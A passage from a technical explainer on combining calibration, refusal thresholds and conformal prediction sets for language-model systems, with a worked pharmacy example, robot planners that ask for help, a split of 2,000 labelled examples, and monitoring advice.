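The binned score is perfectly calibrated, but an operator who wants only 250 answers must choose them at random from 500 candidates with the same score, which gives an error rate of 10%. With the fine score, the operator can choose the highest-scoring quarter, which has an error rate of 4%. At an answer rate of 75%, the error rate is 23% with the binned score and 20% with the fine score. The two scores do equally well only at an answer rate of 50%, where the threshold falls between the two bins.

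The operator can avoid the loss by storing both the fine score and the binned score. The system then uses the fine score to decide which answers to give and displays the binned score.

However, the operator should fix the refusal threshold first and then compute the bins using only answers that pass it, so that the displayed percentages describe the answers people see. If the bins are computed first and the system then gives only the highest quarter, the screen shows 90% next to answers that are right 96% of the time.

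### A combined system, step by step

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Conti and colleagues, 2025) describes UniCR, which combines calibration and refusal in one system built around an unmodified language model.

1. It gathers evidence about an answer. This includes the probabilities of the words, the agreement among several answers to the same question, the support or contradiction it finds in retrieved documents, and the results of checks such as unit tests for code.
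2. A small model, by default a logistic regression, turns this evidence into one probability that the answer is right. For long answers, it predicts the share of claims that the documents support.
3. A separate set of labelled examples, 20% of the development data, determines the refusal threshold.
4. The system answers if the probability reaches the threshold. If it falls just short and the documents cover little of the answer, the system can search once more before refusing. A refusal includes the main reason, such as contradictory sources.

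UniCR lowered the ECE by 18–35% on average compared with temperature scaling of the word probabilities. It also reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, by 12–25% on questions and 9–18% on code compared with simple thresholds on the model's own scores. With a target error rate of 5% among the answers given, the measured rates averaged 4.8–5.3%.

Different kinds of evidence helped with different aims. Removing the repeated answers raised the area under the curve by 6–10% but raised the ECE less, so agreement seems to help mainly with ranking. Measuring agreement also adds the most time, since generating three answers took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as running the basic system.

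These results are hard to check because the paper doesn't name the language models or give the sizes of the datasets. Its threshold formula is also wrong as printed. For a tolerated rate of 5%, it sets a threshold that about 95% of the wrong answers in the held-out set pass. This is probably a slip, since the measured error rates would otherwise have been much higher.

Even with the slip corrected, so that only 5% of wrong answers pass, the formula doesn't limit the error rate among the answers given. Suppose the model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and 15 of those wrong answers pass. If 400 right answers also pass, the error rate is 3.6%, but if only 50 do, it is 23%. An operator who needs to limit that rate could use a procedure like CIC from Dong and Shinnou for this step, once its testing order is fixed.

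Oehri and colleagues also claim in their abstract that UniCR "remains valid under distribution shift", but they later acknowledge that the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which a large shift may violate. When they held out certain subjects or recent questions for testing, the error rate stayed within its target and the answer rate fell by one to three percentage points. These results are evidence about those particular shifts and don't establish a general guarantee.

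The pharmacy's familiar and unfamiliar questions are a counterexample. The error rate among answers scored 0.9 rose from 5% to 30% when half of those answers were to unfamiliar questions.

UniCR would do better here if its evidence lowered confidence in unfamiliar answers, for instance when the search finds few relevant documents. It can also set separate thresholds for questions with much and little document support, which protects against a change in the proportions of the two groups. But if the hospital adopts a new first-choice drug and the documents are out of date, the repeated answers and the documents may all agree on the old drug.

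UniCR uses conformal methods only to decide when to refuse. It doesn't return prediction sets, so it addresses two of the three aims.

### Robots that ask for help

A system can also use prediction sets to decide when to act alone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists KnowNo among several planning methods with formal guarantees.

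A language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction keeps those above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, as when someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the robot asks a person to choose.

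If the person always chooses correctly from the set, the plan fails only when the set does not contain the right option. A coverage target of 85% therefore guarantees that at least 85% of plans are right, however good or bad the model's probabilities are.

If a task has five independent steps and each is covered 90% of the time, all five will be covered only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats each held-out task as one example and records the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in it. A threshold set from these values covers every step of a new task at the chosen rate.

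| Task | Language model | Target | Right plans | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | PaLM 2 | 75% | 76% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | PaLM 2 | 85% | 87% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks, planning only | GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | 86% of trials |

GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain option letters, so its scores were worse. The guarantee still held, but people had to help more often. The guarantee covers only the plan, and the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, so it completed only 76% of the tasks in the kitchen.

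A better score reduces the need for help. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo look up similar examples with explanations and reason about whether an instruction was ambiguous before it scored the options. They compared this method with KnowNo on 200 safety-focused household tasks, with a target of 85%.

| Method | Set contains the intended action | Asked for help | Asked about clear instructions | Wrong when certain |
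|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, no conformal step | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Both conformal methods came close to the target or exceeded it, but KnowNo asked for clarification on half of the instructions that were already clear. The last column shows the same problem as the pharmacy's one-option sets. Although the overall target was 85%, KnowNo was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it acted without asking.

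The version without conformal prediction did better on almost everything, although it has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

A system can also get help from a stronger model. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) trained a small detector that decides when a simulated robot should hand control to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The robot consulted Astra in 61 of 200 trials, and Astra immediately handed control back in 48 of them. All 139 trials without a consultation succeeded. The overall success rate rose only from 95.5% to 97.5%, a difference of four trials.

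Many of the requests were unnecessary. When the researchers replayed the moments at which the robot first asked for help, it succeeded on its own 78% of the time. In one group of easy tasks, it asked for help in 38% of trials but succeeded alone in 96% of replays, probably because the detector's training data for those tasks contained too many failures. The detector's thresholds came from separate data but had no conformal guarantee.

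### How to divide 2,000 labelled examples

The rule for temperatures and conformal thresholds applies to a whole combined system: each step needs labelled examples that earlier steps have not used.

Reusing tuning examples to set a conformal threshold does more damage when the tuning method is more flexible. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, used the same 1,000 examples for both steps. Coverage hardly fell when they tuned a single temperature, but it fell much more when they used vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, or retrained part of the network. In a larger test of vector scaling, the loss of coverage roughly halved as the number of examples grew from 6,000 to 10,000. An operator who is short of labels can therefore reuse them to tune one temperature with little practical risk, but the exact guarantee no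 longer applies.

Suppose the pharmacy has 2,000 labelled questions and wants a system with all three features. The system will answer some questions directly, with a percentage next to each answer, and send the rest to a pharmacist with a short list of options. If the system answers about 60% of questions, this is one reasonable split.

| Job | Examples | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the fine score | 400 | A logistic regression on a few kinds of evidence |
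| Set the refusal threshold | 600 | About 360 accepted answers |
| Compute displayed percentages and list threshold | 600 | About 360 accepted answers and 240 withheld questions |
| Test the finished system | 400 | About 240 accepted answers and 160 withheld questions |

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the pharmacy needs a refusal threshold that lets through at most 10 errors in 360 accepted answers, or 2.8%. The limit would be about 3.9% if the pharmacy could use all 2,000 labeled examples for this step instead of dividing them among several jobs.

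The next 600 examples can serve two purposes because each question is either answered or withheld. The 360 accepted answers determine the displayed percentages. If these are split into three bins of 120, a bin with 117 correct answers could have a true accuracy from about 92% to over 99%. The pharmacy might do better to display one figure for all accepted answers until it has more labels.

The 240 withheld questions set the conformal threshold for the pharmacist's lists. They are a valid calibration group on their own because the refusal rule was fixed on other examples. With a target of 90%, the true coverage will usually be between 86% and 94%.

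If both guarantees hold, at most 5% of the direct answers will be wrong, and about 10% of the lists will miss the right option. When the system answers 60% of questions directly, that means at most 30 wrong answers and about 40 lists without the right option per 1,000 questions.

The test examples are meant to catch serious mistakes, such as a threshold formula that lets through 95% of the wrong answers. They can't confirm the 5% limit, because seven errors in 240 accepted answers would be compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 6%.

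Some operators will want more certainty about the coverage they get from their one held-out set. Ren and colleagues used 400 held-out examples and wanted 99% confidence that the true coverage was at least 85%. By our calculation, they had to aim for average coverage of about 89%, which makes the prediction sets larger. Labelling the 400 examples took 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and about four hours for tasks with several steps.

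### Which conflicts have a remedy

The conflicts among the three aims have different causes, so no single remedy works for all of them.

| Conflict | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Binned scores can be certified but rank answers poorly | One number does several jobs | Rank by the fine score and display the binned one |
| A temperature that gives accurate percentages can enlarge APS sets | One number does several jobs | Use separate temperatures |
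| Fewer errors mean fewer answers | The score separates right from wrong imperfectly | A better score or a better model |
| Higher coverage means longer lists or more requests for help | The score separates right from wrong imperfectly | A better score or a better model |
| Good averages hide poor results for some kinds of question | The operator doesn't know the mix of inputs, or lacks labels for some of them | Labels for each important group |
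| Thresholds fail when questions or right answers change | The operator doesn't know the new inputs or answers | Recent inputs and, for changed answers, new labels |

Using separate numbers costs little apart from the extra labelled examples, so operators have no good reason to accept the first two conflicts.

A better score can ease the next two problems but can't remove them. Introspective planning removed most of KnowNo's needless questions. But a robot can't learn from any score which of two suitable bowls a person has in mind, so asking is the right choice when the instruction is ambiguous.

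The last two conflicts depend on facts about deployment that the old examples don't contain. Gupta and colleagues prove that reweighting can restore a calibration guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed, provided the operator knows the weights and they are bounded. Their guaranteed margin grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weight, which is a factor of 81 for the pharmacy's weights of 5 and 0.56. This bound is pessimistic, because the effective sample size implies that the margin should grow by a factor of only about 1.7.

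### What to report and what to monitor

An operator should report each measurement together with the one that could make it misleading:

- the error rate among the answers given, with the answer rate and an upper confidence bound;
- the ECE of those answers, with the AUROC and the number of answers in each bin;
- the coverage of the prediction sets, with their average size, the share that contain every option and the accuracy of the one-option sets.

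The operator should repeat these figures for every group that matters, such as questions in each language. The operator should also state when and where the held-out examples came from, which examples each step used, and the model version, prompt, temperature and numerical precision. A change in any of these settings can invalidate a threshold.

After launch, the operator can look for some warning signs without labels by tracking the answer rate, the average confidence, the size of the prediction sets and the share of empty sets. A change in either direction deserves attention, even one that looks like an improvement, such as the shorter sets in Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests.

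Other problems appear only in labelled samples. Suppose a pharmacist checks 100 randomly chosen direct answers each month and raises an alarm at 10 or more errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 3%. If the rate has risen to 15%, the chance of catching it is about 94%. The sample must be random rather than drawn from nurses' reports, because nurses who trust a wrong answer won't report it.

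Repeated checks produce more false alarms. At a steady error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 29%. Gupta and colleagues give bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so an operator can check the results as often as it likes. But these bounds are wider. After 1,000 labelled answers with 80% accuracy, the margin is 14 percentage points at 90% confidence, compared with 4 for a bound that the operator computes only once.

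The withheld questions need checking too. The pharmacist already answers them, and can also record whether the model's hidden answer was right and whether the list contained the right option. The first record measures how many refusals were unnecessary, and the second measures coverage.
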